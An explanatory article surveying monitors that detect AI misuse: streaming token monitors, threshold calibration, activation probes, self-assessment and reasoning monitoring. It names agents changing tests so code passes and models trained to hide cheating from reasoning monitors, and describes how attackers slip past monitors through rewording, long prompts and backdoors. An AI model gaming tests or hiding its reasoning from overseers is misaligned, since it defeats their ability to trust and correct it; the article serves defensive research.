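Whether users notice a delay depends on whether the monitor keeps up with the model. HaloGuard 2.0 can check 64 responses at once in steps of 23.7 milliseconds on a single H100, a high-end chip. Lenin and colleagues report this as 0.37 milliseconds per token, which is the right figure for compute use. But each response must wait for the whole step, so a model that writes more than about 42 tokens a second in each response would get ahead of the monitor. Monitors that reuse the model's own activations avoid most of this work. SingProbe, the monitor in the Ant Group report, lengthened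 the time between tokens by less than 0.5%.

Even a fast monitor lets some harmful text through, because it must process a few harmful tokens before it can react. Lenin and colleagues advise companies that can't accept this to hold back a short stretch of text before showing it. At 50 tokens a second, a 20-token buffer would delay the text by 0.4 seconds, and the user would see nothing harmful if the monitor reacted within 20 tokens of the first harmful one.

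### The Streaming Content Monitor

Before 2025, developers who wanted to stop responses early mostly took a monitor trained on complete responses and ran it repeatedly on unfinished ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues argued that this was bound to work badly because the monitor hadn't been trained to judge unfinished responses. In June 2025 they published the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), which they had trained to do this, and FineHarm, its training data.

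FineHarm contains about 29,000 prompts with responses. Some came from an existing collection, WildGuard, and a model without safety training wrote others. Training a monitor on single tokens requires a label for each token, and labelling millions of words by hand would have been too expensive. The researchers instead had a language model label each sentence, then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful and everything else as harmless. This method labels about a third of the words in harmful responses as harmful, spread fairly evenly from beginning to end.

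SCM is a language model with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), adapted to score tokens. During training it also has a second scorer that judges the complete response. A consistency term ties the two together: if the whole response is harmful, at least one token should be too. The term is calculated as

1 − whole-response score + whole-response score × highest token score

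If the whole response scores 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2, this value is 0.28, and training pushes it towards 1 by raising the token score or lowering the whole-response score. The researchers remove the whole-response scorer after training, but by then the token scorer has learned something about how a response is likely to end given how it starts.

On FineHarm's test set, the 7-billion-parameter SCM caught 97.2% of harmful responses and stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. On average, it stopped a response after reading 18% of it, and it caught more than 80% of harmful responses within the first 30% of their tokens. An ordinary monitor of the same size, trained on complete responses and run on unfinished ones, caught 98.4% of harmful responses but stopped 37% of harmless ones.

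SCM did much worse on other data. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured SCM's average F1 as 74.5 on three benchmarks of harmful responses, compared with 97.2 on FineHarm. The labels may be part of the reason, because a harmless verb counts as harmful if it is in a harmful sentence. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, a manual inspection found substantial noise in the labels. The report also objects more broadly that harm usually lies in a combination of words, so a single token often has no correct label.

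### Other ways to find where harm begins

Later monitors mostly differ in how they make up for the lack of good token labels. To label tokens for Qwen3Guard-Stream, its developers cut each harmful response off at every token and had a model continue it several times. Lenin and colleagues explain that the label goes to the earliest point from which most continuations are unsafe, provided that a language model acting as judge agrees. This method takes context into account but requires generating an enormous amount of text. The 4-billion-parameter version averages an F1 of 81.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 83.6 for its sister model that reads complete responses, so judging early lowers F1 by about 2.6 points on these tests.

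*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba, describes a small add-on that reads the model's activations and keeps a running summary of the evidence. Training it requires only one label for each response. The training pushes the scores of the first ten tokens towards harmless and those of the last ten towards the label of the whole response. It also penalises scores that jump about or fall, on the assumption that a response starts harmless and, once harmful, stays harmful. This assumption is reasonable for a response that gradually becomes harmful, but wrong for one that begins with the dangerous instructions.

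The training matters because the score at any single token can stop a response in Kelp, and a monitor that is accurate at the last token can still be unreliable before it. Without the training, the add-on's F1 on WildGuard prompts was 0.84 when only the last token's score counted, but 0.51 when any token could trigger a stop. With it, the second figure rose to 0.83.

Li, Wu and colleagues also criticised the usual test data, in which older models or people wrote the responses. A monitor that reads a model's activations may behave differently when that model is processing another model's text than when it is writing its own. Their benchmark, StreamGuardBench, therefore contains 268,000 prompts and responses from ten models, each of which wrote its own responses.

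The source of the training data mattered too. A version of Kelp for the model Qwen3-8B worked nearly as well when trained on responses from the closely related Qwen3-14B, but notably worse when trained on responses from Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing every flagged response with a refusal cut the share of harmful responses from 16.5% to 2.0%, and the model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped only from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10.

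NExT-Guard adapts a monitor built for complete responses so that it can act while a response is being written, without using token labels or training a new classifier. It separates the monitor's internal activity into many features and selects those, typically 32, that differ most between harmful and harmless examples. At each token, it adds up the strength of these features and stops the response if the total is too high.

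Fang and colleagues report that NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3 on three benchmarks, against 77.0 for the best rival streaming monitor. Nearly all of this lead comes from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the best rival 63.7. It scored lower than the best rival on BeaverTails, 81.2 against 84.6, and was practically level on the third benchmark.

SingProbe also learns from labels for whole responses, but gives most weight to the tokens it already scores as most dangerous. This keeps the harmless opening of a harmful response from counting as harmful, and for harmless responses it concentrates training on the tokens most likely to cause a false alarm. The weighting starts only once the scores differ enough, because early in training the highest scores are largely due to chance.

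### Judging the prompt instead of the answer

A streaming monitor can score well on most test collections without using the response, because the harmful responses in them follow harmful prompts and are harmful from the first word. A monitor that reacts only to the prompt will therefore catch most of the harm very early.

In FineHarm, 12,677 of the 12,837 harmful responses answer harmful prompts, as do 6,091 of the 16,245 harmless ones. A monitor that took this shortcut and flagged every response to a harmful prompt would therefore have a recall of 98.8% and a precision of 67.5%. The ordinary monitor that Li, Sheng and colleagues ran on unfinished responses had almost the same scores, with a recall of 98.4% and a precision of 67.9%, though this doesn't prove that it ignored the responses. SCM had a precision of 97%, so it must have used more than the prompt. It may have needed little more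 than the first few words of the response, which often reveal whether the model is refusing.

To test for the shortcut, Lenin and colleagues prepared 332 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt. One response turned harmful part-way through and the other stayed harmless. A monitor passes if it stops only the harmful response. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 passed on only 13.9% of pairs. It stopped both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. When it stopped a harmful response, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

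The training data caused this. Of the 144,721 harmful responses used to train this version, 97.8% were harmful from the first token, so training did almost nothing to teach the monitor to wait for the text. Lenin and colleagues created another 106,043 responses to correct this. Each harmless response is paired with a harmful one that answers the same prompt in similar words and at similar length. About half of the harmful ones begin with harmless text, such as a warning, an overview or a refusal. A generator wrote the harmless and harmful parts separately, so the researchers know exactly where the harm begins.

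Two failed attempts show why the pairs have to match closely. When the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching harmful responses, the false-positive rate halved but recall dropped by 17 points, apparently because the monitor treated whole subjects as safe. In another attempt, different models wrote the two halves of each pair. The pass rate on the paired test rose to 88%, but F1 on the ordinary benchmarks hardly changed. The researchers think the monitor had partly learned to tell the two models' writing apart.

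The released monitor averages the parameters of the original and corrected versions. Its mean F1 on six benchmarks is 83.6, up from 72.8, but the averaging partly undoes the correction. In an earlier round of the work, the corrected version detected 72.6% of the harm that began mid-response, while the averaged version detected only 47.6%, even though it did better on the benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly don't test timing, so choosing the model with the best F1 meant choosing one that was worse at streaming monitoring.

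The F1 gain is probably somewhat inflated. The researchers kept the benchmark texts out of the corrective data, but they designed that data partly around the first version's mistakes on the same six benchmarks. Even with this advantage, the released monitor stopped 14.3% of the harmless benchmark responses and missed 19.5% of the harmful ones.

SingStreamBench, which the Ant Group team published with SingProbe, can test any streaming monitor for the shortcut. It has 210 manually verified cases and a larger version with 2,428. Some cases pair a harmful request with a refusal, or a harmless opening with a harmless continuation, and a monitor should let these through. In others, background information or a disclaimer comes before the harmful part, or the user hides one harmful question among several harmless ones. To find where harm begins, a language model checked each response after every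 sentence and recorded where the text so far first became unsafe. This avoids labelling single words.

The team calculated one AUC for telling harmful responses from harmless ones and another for doing the same with tokens. They rebuilt Kelp on their own model and data.

| Monitor | SingStreamBench, whole responses | SingStreamBench, tokens | FineHarm, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (4 billion parameters, strict setting) | 0.967 | 0.890 | 0.954 |
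| Kelp (rebuilt) | 0.994 | 0.909 | 0.951 |
| SingProbe | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.955 |

On FineHarm, the three are practically equal. On SingStreamBench, Kelp is the best at detecting whether a response is harmful but clearly worse than SingProbe at locating the harmful part. SingProbe's training method isn't the only one with this advantage. A rebuilt version of Anthropic's method, which also gives more weight to high-scoring tokens, scored 0.953 at the token level and was slightly ahead on the larger version of the benchmark. SingProbe's developers also designed the benchmark, so independent results would be more convincing.

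Fang and colleagues had people mark the first harmful token in 300 responses, then compared these points with where three monitors stopped the response. NExT-Guard's stopping points followed the human marks closely, while SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to stop too early. Fang and colleagues attribute the early stops to the monitors reacting to keywords. Qwen3Guard-Stream may also stop early because its labels mark the point from which harm is likely to follow, which can come before any harmful word. Whatever the reason, a user with a harmless question loses the answer if the monitor wrongly predicts harm.

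False-alarm rates for these monitors vary widely with the test. SingProbe flagged an average of 0.01% of responses across five collections of harmless prompts, but four of the five consist of mathematics, programming or school science questions. HaloGuard's false-alarm rate of 14.3% was measured on benchmarks with many responses on sensitive subjects.

### Keeping false alarms below a limit

A company that knows what its harmless traffic looks like can set the threshold to suit that traffic. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this while keeping the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit for whole responses, not just single tokens. The method works with any score and needs no further training.

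It relies on a simple fact: a monitor that stops at the first score above a threshold will stop a response if, and only if, the highest score in that response is above the threshold. The company therefore collects n harmless responses, runs the monitor on each to the end and notes the highest score. It then lowers the threshold as far as it can while

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where m is the number of these responses that the monitor would stop and ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The added 1 allows for the next response, which could itself be a false alarm. (Schirmer and colleagues use scores for safety, so their monitor reacts to low scores, but the calculation is the same.)

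With 999 harmless responses and a 1% limit on false alarms, the company can accept nine false alarms in its sample. With a limit of 0.01%, it needs at least 9,999 responses, and at that minimum it can't accept any false alarms. A long response gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, but the method already accounts for this because it uses the highest score from the whole response.

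This version keeps the false-alarm rate below the limit on average over all the samples the company might have drawn, but an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that is too low. A stricter version keeps the rate below the limit for all but a chosen small share of possible samples, such as 5%. It sets a higher threshold, so the monitor misses more harm. It also usually needs more data. For a limit of 0.01% at 95% confidence, it needs about 30,000 responses by the rule of three, instead of 9,999.

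Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with a more elaborate approach, the sequential test. At each step, the test estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a harmful response than in a harmless one. To limit false alarms to 1%, the standard form stops the response when this ratio reaches 100. Unlike a plain threshold, the sequential test uses the pattern of all the scores, but the company has to train a separate estimator for every step.

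The comparison covered mathematical solutions, where the monitor looked for wrong answers, and two collections of harmful text: FineHarm and a set of conversations in which testers had attacked a model. The plain thresholds stayed within their limits throughout. One of the two sequential tests exceeded its limit at 5% and 10% on solutions by Mistral-7B, probably because its estimates were inexact. The sequential tests found more of the wrong mathematical answers, but much later than the plain thresholds, which reacted about halfway through the solution. The plain thresholds caught the most harm on FineHarm, and one of the sequential tests caught the most in the conversations.

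The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. With SCM's scores on FineHarm, recall was close to 100%, but SCM had been trained on the same kind of data. With scores from Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety model, recall on the attack conversations stayed below 80%. On the mathematical problems, the researchers also replaced a specialised checking model with the writing model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation. At a false-alarm limit of 30%, recall fell from over 90% to about 50%.

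That limit also shows how far these experiments are from live monitoring. The limits in the test of the score that takes less compute ranged from 5% to 50%. A service with one harmful response in 10,000 would need a limit hundreds of times lower than 5%, and recall could be very different there.

The guarantee depends on the sample and the live responses being exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. For the false-alarm limit, this has to hold only for harmless responses, so a new jailbreak can sharply reduce recall without breaking the limit. The limit fails when ordinary use changes, for example when a new version of the model writes longer answers, or when a school project prompts thousands of pupils to ask about chemical weapons in the First World War.

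The sample must also contain no harmful responses, but a large random sample of live responses may well include some. With a limit of 0.01%, if even one high-scoring harmful response were left in by mistake, the company would have to raise the threshold above that response's score, and the monitor would then miss others like it. Someone therefore has to read the highest-scoring responses and remove any harmful ones before the company sets the threshold.

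## Judging the text or reading the model's internal activity

Some streaming monitors, such as SCM and HaloGuard 2.0, check the text of a response, while others, such as Kelp and SingProbe, read the activations of the model generating it. A company faces the same choice for checks that run at any other time. Text has the advantage that reviewers can read it themselves. Using activations takes little extra compute because the model has already produced them, and they might contain information that the text doesn't. Two studies from autumn 2026 give reason to doubt that they contain much more.

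### Rules, classifiers and language-model judges

The check that takes the least computation looks for content already on a list. For example, Anthropic compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material using hashes, which are short fingerprints that software calculates from files. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so image matching usually relies on perceptual hashes, which stay almost the same when somebody resizes or compresses the picture. A match is very strong evidence, but the check misses new images because they aren't in the database.

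Keyword and pattern rules work well when the harm has to leave recognisable text in the transcript. An agent can't reach a website without an address, so the first scan in Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts looked for public IP addresses and web addresses. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant material. Anthropic acknowledges that this search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which included the fourth incident.

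Rules fail when harm depends on meaning. "Your card is frozen" appears both in the fraudster's text message and in a bank's genuine warning. Nearly all the flags from the hate speech word list mentioned earlier were wrong.

A trained text classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of words tend to appear in harmful text. One of the simplest, a TF-IDF classifier, counts the words and short phrases in a text, gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts, and adds up a learned score for each. It needs hardly any computing power. Larger classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters, are language models retrained to label text as safe or unsafe. They take context into account, but detecting a new kind of harm usually requires new labelled examples and more training.

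A general language model can instead judge a conversation against a written policy. The company can then change the rules by editing a paragraph, and the model can explain its verdict to a reviewer. This is expensive because the judge has to read the policy and the whole conversation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a judge as capable as the monitored model could double the cost of the service.

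*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* argues for using more expensive models. It treats detecting misuse as an ability like any other, so more powerful models should recognise subtler cases. That is plausible for a request whose purpose only an expert would understand, but the results for Gemini show that the newest model isn't always the best judge.

### How an activation probe works

To build a probe, developers first choose one of the model's layers, often near the middle, and record its activations for each token. These form a list of numbers, h, which is several thousand entries long in a large model. The developers repeat this for many conversations that already have labels, and a training program finds a weight for every entry. The weights form a second list, w, and the training program also finds a constant, b. To score a new token, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight,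 adds up the products (written w·h) and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If h had only three entries, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8, then w·h would be 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 = 1.5. With b at −1, the probe would compute sigmoid(0.5), which is 0.62.

The probe must then combine the values for all the tokens into one score, and how it combines them matters a great deal in long conversations. Suppose w·h + b is 5 for every harmful token and −1 for every harmless one. A 60-token prompt with 20 harmful tokens averages 1, for a score of 0.73. If an attacker hides the same 20 tokens in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is almost exactly −1 and the score is 0.27. Taking the highest value instead gives 0.99 in both cases, but a single misjudged token among the 900,000 can then cause a false alarm.

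*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced two compromises. Softmax averages the scores of all the tokens but gives more weight to high scores, while the maximum of rolling means averages the scores in each short run of tokens and takes the highest average. The researchers tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations. They assumed that the model was already answering users, so obtaining its activations required no extra computation. Checking text from another source would mean running the 70-billion-parameter model just to obtain them.

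### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues developed probes that detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and Google has deployed probes in Gemini based on this work. These prompts are hard to identify because a programmer who wants to fix a vulnerability may ask much the same question as a criminal who wants to exploit it.

The main difficulty was handling long prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, but the activations for many such prompts don't fit in the training hardware's memory, and including them made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers therefore trained most of their probes only on short prompts and looked for a design that would still work on long ones.

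The one they selected starts from an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. It calculates a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and takes the highest. If v(j) is the value of token j and α(j) its weight, the average for one run is

sum of α(j) × v(j) / sum of α(j)

with both sums covering the ten tokens. A harmful sentence can no longer disappear among a million harmless tokens, and one odd token is less likely to trigger a flag. The next table compares this windowed probe with simpler probes and with three Gemini models that judged the text of the prompt.

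| Monitor | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 10.6% |
| Windowed probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
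| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every long attack, as expected from the arithmetic above. One probe that relied on the highest values caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.2% for the windowed probe.

The researchers chose thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. Even so, if 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a monitor that caught 91.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of other prompts would be correct in about 1 of every 78 flags.

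The windowed probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model judge. Its weighted average error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash, 2.2% for Pro and 3.7% for Flash Lite. In Kramár and colleagues' results, another version of the probe had an error of 2.5%, higher than both Flash and Pro, although they write that it outperforms all the language models. The uncertainty is wide enough that "comparable", which they use elsewhere, is a fairer description.

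The averages don't show that the windowed probe and Flash were better at catching different kinds of attack. The probe missed 26% of attacks that emerged gradually over several messages, while Flash missed 14%. The probe also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story, while Flash missed 21%. But the probe was better at spotting known jailbreaks and attacks buried in long prompts. A company can combine the two methods by sending only the probe's uncertain cases to a language model.

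Flash Lite's poor results on long attacks support using more capable judges, but Pro missed nearly twice as many short attacks as Flash. Pro also raised fewer false alarms, so it may simply have had a higher threshold for calling something an attack. Because the judges gave only a yes or no, the researchers couldn't adjust the threshold to find out. They tried eight other prompts for the judges, without significant improvement.

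All of these tests covered only prompts, so they don't show how well a probe would detect a harmful response. Kramár and colleagues also say that their methods do little against attackers who keep adapting their prompts to get past the monitor.

### Learning only what is normal

The probes described so far learn from examples of harm. An anomaly detector learns only from ordinary conversations and flags whatever differs from them. In a simple version, developers calculate the mean μ(i) and the standard deviation s(i), a measure of spread, for each activation i across many harmless conversations. The detector then measures how far a new conversation is from normal:

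distance² = sum over i of ((h(i) − μ(i)) / s(i))²

SafetyNet (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) uses this approach to look for backdoors, which are hidden reactions that somebody has trained into a model so that a particular phrase makes it produce harmful text. It combines several detectors because a model might evade one of them by representing the same information differently. Chaudhary and Barez reported 96% accuracy, but accuracy is not very informative when harm is rare.

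Anomaly detection doesn't require anyone to foresee the harm, but most unusual conversations are harmless. A request in a rare dialect, or for a knitting pattern in an obscure notation, may be further from normal than an ordinary scam. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, and a detector flags all of those plus the most unusual 0.5% of harmless ones. Only about 1 flag in 51 would be correct. A real detector would probably do worse, because many harmful requests don't look unusual. For a language model, writing a fake bank message for a fraudster is much like writing any other customer notice.

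Anomaly detection works better for backdoors than for most misuse, because a backdoor's trigger puts the model into a state that ordinary conversations rarely produce. For most misuse, an anomaly detector is more useful for finding new examples for people to label than for deciding which accounts to suspend.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

In self-assessment, Claude itself acts as the language-model judge, assessing the conversation after each response. This avoids most of the computation a separate judge would need, because Claude's intermediate results from the conversation are still stored in the KV cache. Claude has to process only a short added instruction and write its assessment. A separate judge would have to process the whole conversation and the policy, or 12,000 tokens for an 8,000-token conversation and a 4,000-token policy.

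Claude writes about ten tokens for an assessment, which adds less than 2% to the computation. Anthropic's earlier safeguards added about 24%, according to Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, an article in a Bangladeshi newspaper. Ten tokens are too few for the one-sentence explanation that Zhang and colleagues describe, so Claude presumably writes one only when it finds something wrong. The later conversation does not include the assessments. Every Claude model since Fable 5 has the system, according to Business Today.

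*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Anthropic trained Claude to do this. In the first stage, the stronger model Claude Mythos Preview read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Anthropic trained Claude to reproduce only the assessments, not the conversations before them, so that Claude wouldn't learn to imitate harmful requests.

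In the second stage, reinforcement learning, Claude practised on simulated conversations and received a score for each assessment. The score depended on whether the format was valid and whether Claude had correctly identified the violation, its category and subcategory, and any refusal. It also depended on how closely Claude's priority rating matched Mythos Preview's.

The recall figures for Fable 5, 78% overall and 94% for high-priority conversations, are measured against the verdicts of the stronger classifier mentioned earlier, a language model with its own instructions for judging the same conversations. This comparison leaves out harm that both systems miss. But it can also make self-assessment look worse than it is, because a harmful conversation that Claude correctly flags and the stronger model misses counts as a false positive.

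Claude's self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed, according to Zhang and colleagues. In August it identified more than 100,000 violations involving child sexual abuse by a single customer, according to Prothom Alo, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities. In September it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to automate romance and investment scams, according to 凤凰网. These cases don't show how much serious misuse the system overlooks.

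In a test of four model sizes, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. This test presumably used a different set of conversations, since the largest model did better than the 78% reported for Fable 5. In another test, the researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Recall for the missing category barely fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% or more. Claude's general training already covers what fraud is, so it may have needed the examples mainly to learn the format and where to draw the line.

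Self-assessment worked much less well against attackers when the researchers used it to block responses, cutting the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers can also see which message triggered a block and keep rewording it until it passes. They get no such feedback from a silent flag, which is one reason Anthropic uses self-assessment only for later review.

When Claude assesses a conversation in which a jailbreak persuaded it to answer, the jailbreak is still in the text and may mislead it again. But Claude can now also see its answer, and instructions for stealing card numbers may be easier to recognise as harmful than the question that led to them.

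### Monitors and models miss the same requests

A monitor can have high recall without preventing much harm if it mostly flags requests that the model would have refused anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested how often this happens. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. Language models and human annotators confirmed that the three versions of each request asked for the same thing.

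He then gave every version to the model Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. It answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Of the 344 requests that it refused when blunt but answered in a softer form, 297 received at least one answer that two independent graders both considered harmful, so the softer wording had not made most of them safe to answer.

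Karne set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. The next table gives recall on the indirect versions. The last column shows how many of those 344 requests got past the monitor in a form the model answered.

| Monitor | Evidence | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Passed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% | 321 |
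| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text and a written policy | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | Activations | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | Activations | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 66% | 24% | 261 |

The internal-state monitors were better than every text monitor at catching requests that the model refused, but worse than all of them except Llama Guard 3 at catching requests that it answered. On the same indirect requests, AUC was 0.91 for the linear probe and 0.92 for the attention probe, so it would not have revealed the problem.

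Adding monitors didn't solve the problem either. With all seven in use and a combined false-positive rate of 1%, 184 requests passed, more than with gpt-oss-safeguard alone. The monitors tended to miss the same requests.

Karne proposes that monitors and models both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, he measured the average difference in Qwen3Guard's activations between indirect and blunt requests, then added it to the activations while Qwen3Guard read indirect ones. The text stayed the same, but the share of answered requests that it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. The same change calculated from harmless requests had almost as much effect, so Qwen3Guard was reacting largely to bluntness.

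Training can reduce this reliance on wording. When Karne trained Qwen3Guard on all three versions of harmful requests, its recall on unseen requests that had been answered rose from 24% to 98%, compared with 42% when trained on the same data without the rewordings. It also flagged more harmless text. Adding harmless requests in matching indirect, direct and blunt versions lowered recall to 89% but removed the false alarms on indirect phrasing. Another common remedy, adding harmless requests that sound alarming, undid the improvement on other benchmarks because it taught the monitor to give less weight to indirect wording.

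Flagging a request the model would refuse is useful if the company wants to know who is making it. Somebody who asks bluntly for ransomware and gets a refusal may ask more carefully the next day, and a flag on the first request makes the second easier to interpret. Karne argues that catching such requests adds nothing, which is true if the monitor's only task is to block them.

The test also covered only monitors that read requests. A mildly worded question can lead to an answer full of explicit instructions, which a monitor that reads the response, as self-assessment does, could recognise. Because Claude also records whether it refused, Anthropic could answer Karne's criticism directly by calculating recall separately for conversations in which Claude helped.

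### Comparing a probe with the model's own refusal

If a model's activations contain information about harm that its behaviour doesn't reflect, a monitor that reads them should catch more harmful prompts than the model refuses. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, using 38 ways of reading activations on 15 open models. The prompts were harmful and harmless requests that had been reworded, framed persuasively or disguised in the style of a jailbreak.

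They treated refusal as if it were a monitor. If a model refused 50 of 1,000 harmless prompts, for instance, they set the probe's threshold so that it also flagged 50 harmless prompts, then compared how many harmful prompts the model refused with how many the probe flagged. Without this step, a probe could catch more harmful prompts just by flagging more prompts overall.

The gain over refusal has two parts. If r is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and the probe catches a share c of those and a share a of the ones it answers, then

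gain = (1 − r) × a − r × (1 − c)

If r is 32% and c is 90%, the probe loses 3.2 percentage points by missing prompts that the model refused. To be 12 points ahead overall, it must catch about 22% of the harmful prompts that the model answered.

Mishra and colleagues read the activations at two places. The first was the last token of the user's request, when the model has read everything but hasn't started its reply. These readings were largely independent of each model's decision to refuse, as a company would want from a separate check, but they detected harm poorly once the wording changed. Even a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same examples ranked prompts by harmfulness more accurately than the original Latent Guard for every model. Other probes did about as well as classifiers that used only the text, and readings at this point caught fewer harmful prompts than the models refused.

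At the second place, the last token before the reply, the readings caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for refusal at the same false-alarm rate. Part of the gain came from undercounted refusals, because the researchers searched replies for stock phrases and missed models that hedged or declined in other words. The readings also followed each model's decision. When two models disagreed about a prompt, each model's readings tended to be higher if it was the one that refused. A score that depended only on the request couldn't show this pattern for both models.

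The 44% may still be useful, since the probe can detect when a model nearly refused but answered anyway. It can do little about requests the model is fully willing to answer, where a second check matters most.

The two studies seem to disagree about the readings at the end of the request. Karne found that they were much lower for requests the model answered than for those it refused, while Mishra and colleagues found them largely independent of refusal. The difference is probably because the second study took into account how many other models refused the same prompt. Blunt requests score highly and most models refuse them, so the readings can be closely linked to refusal in general while revealing little about one model's decision.

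Neither study rules out that activations can add something. Both used open models, and some of their probes were trained on only a few hundred examples, while Google DeepMind trained its probes on more varied data with labels from security experts. But Karne points out that existing evaluations, including DeepMind's, don't test whether the protected model would have answered. The Gemini probes' low error rates may therefore come partly from detecting many attacks that Gemini would have refused anyway.

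### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A pattern-based monitor can read this reasoning as well as the answer, and the reasoning can contain evidence that the answer lacks. For example, an agent may write that it can't find the fault in its program and will change the test so that the program passes, then make an edit that looks innocent. The reasoning can also show that an agent deleted a file by accident.

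A model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models test questions with hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that when they penalised a model in training for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

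Models have changed a great deal since 2025, so a quarter is not a good estimate for current ones, but the practical advice still holds. Incriminating reasoning is a good reason to examine what an agent did, but a company shouldn't skip the check because the reasoning looks innocent. If it wants to keep using reasoning as evidence, it should also avoid training its models to make their reasoning look harmless.

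### When each kind of evidence works best

Hashes are the best choice for known files, and rules are the best choice for harm that has to leave a recognisable mark, such as an internet address or a forbidden command. A trained text classifier suits common kinds of harm for which the company has plenty of labelled examples. It also keeps working when the company replaces the model it monitors, whereas a probe needs retraining because a new model's activations have different meanings.

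Probes make most sense when a company must check every token or every prompt as it arrives and can't afford to run a second model. Normally only the organisation that runs the model can use them, because a business that buys access over the internet doesn't receive the model's activations. Reviewers also can't tell from a probe's score why something was flagged.

A language-model judge is better for ambiguous requests, conversations that change direction and new rules, provided that the company can wait for the verdict and limit how many conversations it sends to the judge. Self-assessment is cheap enough to use on nearly all traffic, but it relies on the same model that may just have been fooled. The company still needs a different judge to detect misconduct by the model itself.

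None of these methods could distinguish the man with the bank message from a real fraud trainer by his first request alone. If both send the same words and receive the same response, the model's activations are the same too.

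## Harm spread across messages, sessions and accounts

A monitor with access to the whole conversation can eventually distinguish the fraud trainer from the fraudster, because they will probably ask for different things after the first request. Decomposition attacks, which divide a harmful task across several requests, are harder to detect because each request looks harmless and only the combination does harm. Pramod and colleagues describe them as cases where a reader would put the chance of harm close to zero after seeing any one message, but close to one after seeing them all.

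*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) mentions a real case in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities. They used language models at each stage of recruitment, for instance to draft cover letters and answer interview questions, which are tasks that honest applicants also ask for help with every day.

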